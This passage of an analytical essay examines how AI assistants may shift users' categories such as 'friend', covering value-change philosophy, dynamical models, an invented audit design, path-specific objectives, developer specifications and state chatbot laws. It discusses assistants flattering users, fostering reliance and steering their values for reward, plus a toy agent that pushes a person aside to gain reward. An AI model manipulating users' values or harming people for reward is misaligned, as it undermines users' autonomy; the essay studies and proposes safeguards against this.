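The assistant's score rises from 0.3 to 0.8, so it now counts as a friend. It would score only 0.5 with her new beliefs and old weights, which is too low to count. Her experience is a good reason to accept the rise from 0.3 to 0.5, because she has found out something true about the assistant. The further rise to 0.8 comes from the change in her weights, so it needs a different justification.

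A defender of Mill could reply that experience teaches people what matters as well as what is true. Perhaps, after months of being listened to, the user realised that being needed had always felt like a burden. That would be a good reason to give being needed less weight. But she might say the same thing if the assistant had suggested it to her, so her account alone wouldn't show which had happened.

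### Weighing past and future selves

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked whether a desire that someone no longer has can still give him a reason to act. If a man wanted above all to be a poet when he was young but has since lost all interest, it seems odd to say that he should write poems now. But anyone who ignores past desires because they are not present has to explain why future desires should count, since those are not present either.

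Another of Parfit's examples favours the earlier self. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. In middle age he does ask. She might understandably feel bound by her promise to the young man, who had foreseen this change and asked her to resist it. Hardly anyone asks an assistant to hold them to their present idea of friendship, so the example supports honouring such requests more than it supports acting as if users had made them.

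Pettigrew proposed a compromise in a 2019 book on choosing for changing selves. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe it as a weighted combination of the values of past, present and anticipated future selves. The two invented assistants show how this might work. Assistant A provides 6 friend-hours a week by the user's old category and 10 by her new one, while Assistant B provides 8 and 8.5. If the old category has weight p, then

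A = 6p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 4p

B = 8p + 8.5(1 − p) = 8.5 − 0.5p

B is better if p is above 3/7, or about 43%. But B would never give her the new category, so if we count only the selves who would actually exist, B scores 8 whatever the weights and is better only if p is above 50%. This rule therefore gives A some credit for having changed her.

The method also needs a common scale for the different selves, and somebody has to choose p, the weight each self receives. Weighting each self by how long she lasts would give most of the weight to a 20-year-old's future selves, and an assistant she uses for decades could influence all of them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that treating a person as a series of time-slices ignores the practical unity that makes her one person. In the method's defence, people do weigh their present and future interests when they save for retirement, and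 stating the weights at least lets others dispute them. But choosing p still means deciding how much authority each self has, which was the original question.

### The cost of holding people to their past

Favouring earlier values has a cost that grows when society is changing. Tomašev and colleagues study this with a model in which a user has values V, her assistant has a record M of those values, and E stands for the values that would serve her best in current social conditions:

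rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its record of her, w is how fast she learns from her surroundings, and λ is how fast the record updates. Because the record averages over her past, it always lags behind her. If E moves at a steady speed v, she ends up behind it by

v(α + λ) / (λw)

With the paper's default values of 0.05 for w and 0.1 for λ, she is 20 time steps behind when the assistant has no pull, 40 when α is 0.1, and 120 when α is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, in this model, a stronger pull always increases the total loss, so any fixed strength above zero produces more loss than no pull.

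In an extended version of the model, social norms also move towards what people currently value. Users' lag then slows the change in norms, which slows users further, a feedback the researchers call double stagnation. Suppose norms respond to people as fast as people learn from norms. With no pull (α = 0), norms then change at 50% of the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. This falls to 33% when α is 0.1 and 14% when α is 0.5.

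These results follow from the assumptions and use no human data. The most important assumption is that E is the best set of values, so falling behind it is a loss by definition. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claims here and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. If norms about friendship were changing because companies had found that lonely customers stay longer, a pull towards the past might protect people. The basic model also leaves out assistants that push users towards something new, which is the main worry about companion apps.

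The proposed remedy is to weaken the pull whenever the user is far from E and restore it once she has caught up. This works in the simulations, but a real assistant would have to know which social changes are worth following. Updating the record faster is easier, and with instant updates the user would again be only 20 steps behind, however strong the pull. But the record would also follow any change in her values that the assistant had caused.

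The argument is still a serious objection to fixing a person's values at the moment she first uses an assistant. A 40-year-old who started at 15 would not want the assistant to hold her to her teenage idea of friendship.

### Judging how the change happened

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* draws on the work of Nora Ammann, who suggests judging whether a change in values is legitimate by the process that produced it. Political philosophy has a similar notion of legitimacy, in which a government can be legitimate because of how it came to power, whether or not its policies are good.

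Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. One man suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. A woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, but only the man directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. A third person watches whatever jazz videos a recommender offers and becomes obsessed with them. Ammann thinks this case has some features of both. Many users of AI assistants are probably in a position similar to the third person's.

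On this account, one can judge a change without first choosing between the old category and the new one. One can ask whether the user had reasons for the change, heard other views, and could have resisted it or gone back. If so, her later values have a claim to authority that approval alone would not give them.

But people accept many changes they did not direct. Antidepressants can alter what someone cares about without giving her any reasons, and parents shape their children's values before the children can object. Defenders of the process view can partly answer both cases. A patient can learn what the drug is for, agree to take it and usually stop taking it. And people do criticise an upbringing that leaves a child unable to question it later. Some worthwhile commitments are harder for the view to accommodate because they work only if they are hard to leave. Ammann accepts that self-determination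 is not the only thing that matters and treats her account as a starting point.

Gradual change is a harder case for this view, and it is the kind one would expect from an assistant. A user may be free to stop on any evening for a year and never have a reason to, because no single conversation changes much. She can revise her idea of friendship throughout that year, but she never notices anything to revise.

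Ammann also argues that we can wrong people by obstructing legitimate change. Defining a value too precisely is one way to obstruct it. If an assistant maximised its user's weekly hours with friends, the assistant and the user might both come to overlook whatever the count leaves out, such as a long letter from an old friend abroad.

Two of the limits that Kanwal and Tran would place on an assistant concern how a person's values change. It should not, on average, increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. They also limit its total influence. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences she is expected to have with the assistant and those she would have under a reference policy. A policy is acceptable only if

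Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

for limits B and δ that the designers choose.

Suppose an assistant moves a user's boundary for "friend" away from the reference by one point a month for six months. The sum is then 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21. If the boundary stays where it is for another six months, the sum grows by 36, to 57. Any lasting change, however small or welcome, will eventually exceed a fixed budget. Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control the speed of change, but the formula controls only the distance from the reference, so with δ set at 6, a shift of 6 points in one night would pass.

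Designers could repair both formulas, but a limit on the amount of change would still treat the curious listener and the cult member alike if their tastes moved equally far. The limit on factual errors comes closer to Ammann's distinction because it concerns how the change happened. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have developed anyway is inadequate when that development already includes addiction or discrimination.

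### What she would want on reflection

Another approach is to judge the result by what the user would want under better conditions, instead of by her earlier or later values. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a very powerful AI. Roughly, the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, as far as their wishes would then agree. For a single user, the question would be what she would count as a friend after learning all the relevant facts and thinking for as long as she liked.

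An idealised self is an attractive judge because it would have neither her earlier self's inexperience nor the flattery that may have influenced her later self. But its conclusion may depend on whom she talks to first. She may decide that friends must need each other if she starts with her oldest friend, or that being heard is enough if she starts with her assistant, and either conclusion could hold up however long she kept thinking about it.

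Yudkowsky proposes acting only where the different extrapolations agree. That is a sensible precaution, but like ParetoUD, it may leave very little that an assistant is allowed to do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that better information doesn't settle cases of genuine value change, because the new preferences need not be more informed or rational than the old ones. The paper also says it is far from clear how anyone could put extrapolated volition into practice.

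The paper proposes that general-purpose assistants aim instead for the ideal of a good assistant, which society would have to work out collectively. A good assistant would not assume it knows for certain what its user wants. It would help her make hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and let her values change through exploration and reflection without manipulating or restricting them. Many human roles work this way. For example, a good teacher changes what her students value, and people judge her by the standards of teaching rather than by what the students wanted on the first day.

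For a user whose idea of friendship is changing, however, this standard depends on telling manipulation from acceptable influence, a distinction Ammann's account is meant to draw. The categories "good assistant" and "manipulation" can also shift. If everyone who helps set the standard has used assistants for ten years, they may have become used to behaviour that would have alarmed them at the start. A public standard still has an advantage over one person's private sense of what a friend is, because people have to write it down and argue for it. Others can then compare it with earlier versions and ask people who don't use assistants what they think of it.

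### When the old category gives no answer

A user's old category may never have covered a case like the assistant, although the arguments so far have assumed that she could judge it by either her old category or her new one. The philosophers Guido Löhr and Jeroen Hopster have written about conceptual disruption, in which something new, often a technology, leaves people unsure which concept to apply, either because none fits or because several seem to fit equally well. A standard example is the mechanical ventilator. Before it, breathing, heartbeat and brain function nearly always stopped at about the same time, so nobody had to decide which mattered most to being alive. Doctors and lawmakers had to decide once machines could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working.

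The same thing can happen with "friend". Suppose everyone a user has called a friend both listened to her and sometimes needed her, and nobody else did either of these things. Her judgements would fit a weight of 0.9 on listening and 0.1 on being needed, but also the reverse. An assistant that only listens would score 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. When she calls it a friend, she may be settling the weights for the first time rather than changing them. In that case, her earlier values don't determine whether the assistant is a friend, and a system that tried to follow them would have to invent an answer.

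Most people know someone who listens but never asks for anything, so a researcher could find out before a user's first conversation with an assistant how much being needed matters to her. But every human she has met has feelings, so the researcher couldn't use any human case to find out how much those feelings mattered to her. An appeal to her earlier values may therefore have a sound basis on being needed but not on feelings.

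Her later self has the opposite problem. She may remember that she once expected friends to need her, and could still sort people by that rule, but no longer see why it mattered. Similarly, historians can explain when an eighteenth-century gentleman had to fight a duel, but hardly anyone today misses the idea of honour behind it. Most people would call that progress, but they might be just as untroubled if something valuable had disappeared, so a lack of regret doesn't show that nothing was lost. People who still hold the old category may be better witnesses to its value than she is.

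General theories of value change offer only limited help. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) starts from an account Nicholas Rescher gave more than fifty years ago, which covers several kinds of change, including people acquiring or abandoning values and values spreading to different parts of society. A user who widens her idea of friendship applies an old value to new cases, without gaining or losing one. De Wildt and van de Poel (2024) also observe that the strengths and weaknesses of existing theories are often hard to compare, partly because the theories have a limited empirical basis.

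A person may use a category for the same purpose before and after an assistant changes how she sorts cases, and that shared purpose offers one way to judge the change. This works best for "fact", because she wants to avoid false beliefs at both times. If a looser standard for what counts as a fact leads her into more errors, she has reason to reject it both before and after the change, and a researcher can count the errors.

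It works less well for "friend". If nobody visits her in hospital, she can recognise a loss whichever category she now uses. But people also value friends for their own sake, and on that point her earlier and later selves may disagree. For "creative work", the purposes conflict. A buyer may want a beautiful picture, a teacher may want evidence of what a student can do, and an artist may want recognition for years of practice. A category that includes image generator output could suit the buyer but not the other two, so one user's values, earlier or later, can't settle where the boundary should be.

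## Designing and auditing an assistant that may move categories

A company has to decide whether to keep a feature before philosophers agree on whose values have authority. It can find out who approves of the feature, whether they still approve after hearing from people who disagree, and whether their categories changed in the meantime.

### Before release

Nobody can reliably reconstruct a user's old category once it has moved, so an audit has to begin before release.

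1. A sample of future users sorts a fixed set of borderline cases, mostly about people, and then explains some of the answers. The reasons matter because two people can both refuse to call a neighbour a friend, one because he never needs her and the other because she met him only last month.
2. The company randomly assigns some of these people to wait six months for the assistant, or to use a plainer version. It also recruits people who hardly use assistants at all.
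3. The company writes down which behaviours it will ask people to judge, and which results would lead it to change them.

For a product that already has a billion users, an audit "before release" can only mean one before the next version. It will measure how much the update adds to the change in users' categories, but will miss the changes that earlier versions have already caused.

### Three panels

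After six months, everyone sorts the same cases again. Three panels then read excerpts from conversations and say whether the assistant should have replied as it did.

The first panel is made up of people with little exposure to assistants, whose values stand in for what users valued before they started using one. The second is made up of current users. The third panel reads both verdicts, with the reasons for each in the panellists' own words, before answering. This panel borrows from Ammann's view that later values have more authority if the person had reasons for the change and heard other views.

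Half of the third panel should come from each background, and the auditor should report the two halves separately. Suppose 40% of people with little exposure approve of a reply and 80% of current users do. If 60% of the third panel approves, its members may have reached a considered compromise, or none of them may have changed their minds.

### An invented result

Suppose a company gives four features to four separate random groups of users. Each percentage below comes from 200 people.

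| Behaviour | Little exposure | Current users | Shown both views: little exposure | Shown both views: current users | Users' category | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks after the user's sick mother, whom she mentioned last week | 45% | 82% | 78% | 84% | Unmoved | Keep |
| Tells a user who has quarrelled with a friend that it will never let her down | 30% | 75% | 33% | 41% | Moved | Change |
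| Calls itself the user's friend | 35% | 78% | 38% | 75% | Moved | Disclose |
| Answers a question about medicines without a source | 42% | 70% | 56% | 58% | Unclear | Investigate |

In the case of the sick mother, people with little exposure came to agree with the users after reading their reasons. Perhaps they had not known that users can delete what the assistant remembers. The users' category of friend also had not changed, so the disagreement probably came from missing information, and the company can keep the feature.

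The promise never to let the user down does much worse. Among current users, 75% of those who haven't read the objections approve of it, compared with only 41% of those who have. One objection is that a good friend would encourage the user to make up. Much of the approval seems to have depended on users not having thought of such objections, so the company should change the behaviour.

People disagree about whether the assistant should call itself a friend even though they understand each other's reasons, and neither side has an obvious right to overrule the other. The company could tell new users that long-term users have come to see the assistant differently, and leave the behaviour off by default. This default favours users' earlier values, but a user can change it in a few seconds. Telling new users this may do little on its own, since people in the co-writing experiments shifted their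 opinions even after a warning about bias.

Both halves of the third panel are near the middle on the answers about medicines, which may reflect agreement or politeness. The company can count how many of the unsourced answers are wrong and how often users notice, so it doesn't have to rely on approval here.

If each figure comes from 200 people, a gap of less than about 10 percentage points may be due to chance. A company that tests twenty features should also expect about one gap to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

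The first two panels could agree even if the assistant has changed people's categories, because everyone's may have changed in the same way. The auditor therefore needs the sorted cases as well as the approval rates.

### How the audit can fail

**The comparison group uses assistants too.** Suppose an assistant lowers the boundary for "friend" by 6 points, but half of the comparison group secretly use it as much as the users do. The measured effect falls to 3 points, and the number of people the trial needs in each group rises from 98 to 392. Asking people how much they use AI helps, but it doesn't identify those who have picked up a new idea of friendship from friends who use it. Answers collected before the assistant's release avoid this contamination, but they don't cover behaviours that no one had imagined at the time.

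**Different kinds of people volunteer.** People who still avoid assistants may dislike them, and a panel of current users leaves out everyone who quit. Suppose 1,000 people try an assistant. Of the 600 who stay, 80% approve of it, and of the 400 who leave, 30% do. A panel of current users will show 80% approval, although only 60% of those who tried the assistant approve. The auditor should invite people who left and check how much the panels disagreed before release. If a gap of 40 points was 25 points before release, the assistant caused at most 15 of them, unless the gap would have narrowed without it.

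**Asking about a category can change it.** A user who has never considered whether someone has to need her to be her friend may form a view when a researcher asks, and keep it for six months. To detect this, the auditor can give some people the sorting task only at the end. If they answer differently from people in the same group who did it twice, the first test probably had an effect. Similarly, whichever view the third panel's members read first may influence them more, so the auditor should randomise the order.

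**The company audits itself.** In *AI Companions*, a report on a Stanford workshop co-organised with Anthropic, Hancock, Yang and colleagues (2026) call for partnerships between companies and universities. Companies have the data, and academics have an independence that industry studies often lack. Independence matters especially when measuring the approval rate among current users, because a company that uses this rate to choose between versions of its assistant will tend to choose the ones that move users towards approving.

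### Design choices and their costs

A company can shorten the feedback horizon by training on ratings of single replies. As the recommender experiments showed, it must then also avoid choosing between versions by how many users they retain after three months, because that restores the longer horizon. However, ratings of single replies can miss good effects that take months to appear. A tutor whose students enjoy each lesson may teach them less than one who makes them struggle. These ratings also miss slow harms, so the company should still collect long-term data, but use it to detect problems and not as a training signal.

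Better evidence supports making the assistant seek a relationship less by default. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with relationship-avoiding models saw them more as tools and lost no measurable benefit to their emotional or social health. Some lonely users may still miss the warmth, and the company may lose them to a warmer rival. The designer also has to test the actual setting. Friend ratings in that trial peaked at half strength, so turning warmth down from full to half could make users see the assistant more as a friend.

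Citing sources gives users a repeatable way to check an assistant's claims, but they may start to treat the presence of a link as the check and never open it. To test for this, an auditor could give some participants properly sourced answers and others answers with links that don't support the claims. If both kinds of answer are equally persuasive, the links aren't helping participants tell supported claims from unsupported ones.

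A company can let users set their assistant's style. ChatGPT users can already choose a base style and adjust its warmth and use of emoji, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This respects differences between users, but if someone changes a setting after a year, her choice reflects her later values, which the assistant may have influenced. The company could ask for her preference before the first conversation and show her that original answer whenever she changes the setting. She could also ask the assistant to remind her if she goes a month without mentioning her friends. Like Parfit's nobleman, she would be asking in advance for help in resisting a change she foresaw.

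### Giving no credit for changing the user

Another option is to change the training objective so that it doesn't reward an assistant for moving its users' categories. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose a general method for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Their example is a person's political beliefs, and a category such as "friend" seems to fit as well.

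An agent has an incentive to control something if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. The method cuts this path in the calculation of the reward, though not in the world. If a is an action, ā is a default action and Z is the delicate state, then

ordinary score = U(a, Z(a))

path-specific score = U(a, Z(ā))

Z(a) is the state that would follow from the action, and Z(ā) is the state that would follow from the default. Each action therefore gets credit for everything it achieves except what it achieves by changing Z.

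Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if he were still on the path, so pushing him gains nothing and it goes the long way. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

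Of the two invented assistants, Assistant A provides 6 + 8m friend-hours and Assistant B provides 8 + m, where each hour with the AI counts as m friend-hours. Only A changes the user's category, by raising m from 0 to 0.5. An ordinary objective uses the resulting m, so A scores 10 and B scores 8. A path-specific objective holds m at 0, so B scores higher, by 8 to 6.

Unlike limiting change, this method doesn't penalise an assistant that moves a category as a side effect. It keeps users safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that unintended changes to it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. It is much less clear that categories are stable. The students who judged coloured dots changed what they called blue, although nothing in the experiment was aimed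 at changing it.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same weakness when they tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. They treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because a company may fairly win loyalty through good service. The method slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see.

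The designer must also choose which value of the category to hold fixed. Suppose m has reached a half as a side effect. If the objective uses the current value, A now wins 10 to 8.5, so a change that nobody rewarded has become part of the target. Holding m at its original value avoids this but ties the user to a category she may have had good reason to leave. A third option is to estimate how m would have changed under a trusted default policy. Experiments alone generally can't identify these effects over more than one step, so the estimate would depend on further assumptions. An audit's comparison group could supply a starting point, such as the 2 points by which the controls' boundary moved in the invented trial.

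### What developers say about reliance and independence

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Under this document, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone asks for code without wanting to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

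This standard doesn't specify whether the user should reflect before a year of use or after it, and an assistant that had changed her idea of friendship might pass only if she reflected afterward. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. If people came to expect less of friends, Claude would have a lower standard to meet. The document partly guards against this by appealing to humanity's accumulated wisdom that flattery and fostering isolation are corrosive. That wisdom should change more slowly than any one user does.

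On factual matters, Claude's constitution accepts that people may depend on an AI they can't check, as they might depend on a good doctor, but it wants their trust to respond to whether the AI is reliable. The painkiller test checks whether trust responds in this way. The constitution also treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about. This could catch deliberate steering, but a category can drift without any attempt to influence it.

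OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company intends its models to behave. One of its rules, which neither users nor developers can override, forbids any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire" for meaningful human relationships. Because the rule includes "desire", an assistant would break it by causing a user to stop wanting human company, even if she were perfectly content. On this point, OpenAI gives some authority to what she wanted before the change. The rule doesn't clearly cover a user who wants friends as much as ever but now counts the assistant as one.

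The Model Spec also forbids steering users in pursuit of an agenda, including by selective emphasis, and states that the assistant's goal is to "assist humanity, not to shape it". An assistant could follow the rule against steering, but no company can guarantee that a product so many people talk to every week won't shape humanity, whatever the company intends.

OpenAI has updated the document since October 2025, most recently on 18 August 2026, but its release notes mention no change to the rule about human relationships. Part of the August update concerned teenagers. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that ChatGPT for teenagers should not call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings. This restricts what the assistant calls itself, but a 15-year-old may still think of it as a friend. Even so, a fixed rule makes more sense for teenagers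 than for adults, because some teenagers have no earlier category to consult.

The rule may also help researchers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places people in this version if it estimates that they are under 18. Users just below and just above that age are otherwise similar, so comparing how they sort cases could show whether the teenage version makes a difference. That version also has other features, such as more frequent reminders to take a break, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the word "friend".

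Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI tests for replies that might reinforce unhealthy dependence. OpenAI said an October 2025 update cut undesirable replies by 65% to 80%, based on its own evaluations and clinicians' reviews. These tests measure what the model writes, so an assistant could pass them all while its users' categories moved.

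### What companion-chatbot laws require

Several American states now regulate companion chatbots, though not all of the laws are in force yet.

| State | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York | In force since 5 November 2025 | Disclosure and safety measures, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
| California (SB 243) | In force since 1 January 2026; annual reports begin on 1 July 2027 | Disclosure that the chatbot isn't human, a protocol for mental health crises, and extra protection for minors |
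| Washington (HB 2225) and Oregon (SB 1546) | Enacted in March 2026; take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, plus limits on manipulative engagement of minors |

California's extra protections for minors include blocking sexual content and enforcing regular breaks, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). New York doesn't require companies to report anything, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. In the three West Coast states, individuals can also sue companies, and the reporting duties concern referrals to crisis services, according to Spencer Fane.

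Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, calls the Oregon and Washington laws a new generation because they also cover design and optimising for engagement. That brings them closer to the causes of a category shift. But none of the duties listed here would require a company to find out what its users count as a friend.

Disclosure, the requirement these laws share, is also poorly suited to the problem. It corrects the false belief that a particular chatbot is a person, but many people who call an AI a friend already know it isn't a person. In the survey by Sahandi and Banks, even the users who felt closest to their AI doubted, on average, that it could feel joy or fear.

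The New York and California laws could cover only some of the products where the problem occurs. Knobbe Martens' *State Spotlight* describes them as aimed at AI companions that can sustain human-like relationships over many interactions. Hancock and colleagues argue that companionship is a way of using a chatbot as well as a type of product, so it can arise with any sufficiently capable assistant. A law that covered only apps sold as companions would miss much of this use.

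To find out whether the Oregon and Washington laws affect users' categories, researchers would need to measure those categories before January. But companies may change their products nationwide, which would leave no unaffected state for comparison.

### What has been tested on people

The measures differ greatly in how much evidence supports them.

| Measure | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
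| Less relationship-seeking behaviour | Randomised trial over four weeks | Whether users sort people differently |
| Less flattery | Randomised trial over three weeks, with slightly higher satisfaction with human contact | Whether users' standard for friends changed |
| Warnings about bias | Randomised experiments, in which they failed to prevent shifts in opinion | Whether they protect categories any better |
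| Penalties for induced shifts | Simulated users only | Whether they work on real people |
| Path-specific objectives | Simulations only | Whether categories are stable enough |
| Shorter feedback horizons | Theory and simulations | How much usefulness they cost |
| Cited sources and user-set styles | Already in products | Whether they affect what users count as a fact or a friend |
| Legal duties to disclose | In force in New York and California | Whether they affect categories at all |
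| Three-panel audit | A proposal | Whether the third panel's verdicts would be stable |

On this evidence, a company that wants to act now should start by making its assistant less relationship-seeking and less flattering. In trials with real users, both changes have shown some effect, and neither has measurably reduced users' well-being. The cheapest useful study would repeat one of those trials and add a sorting task about people at the beginning and end. The task would take each participant perhaps ten minutes.
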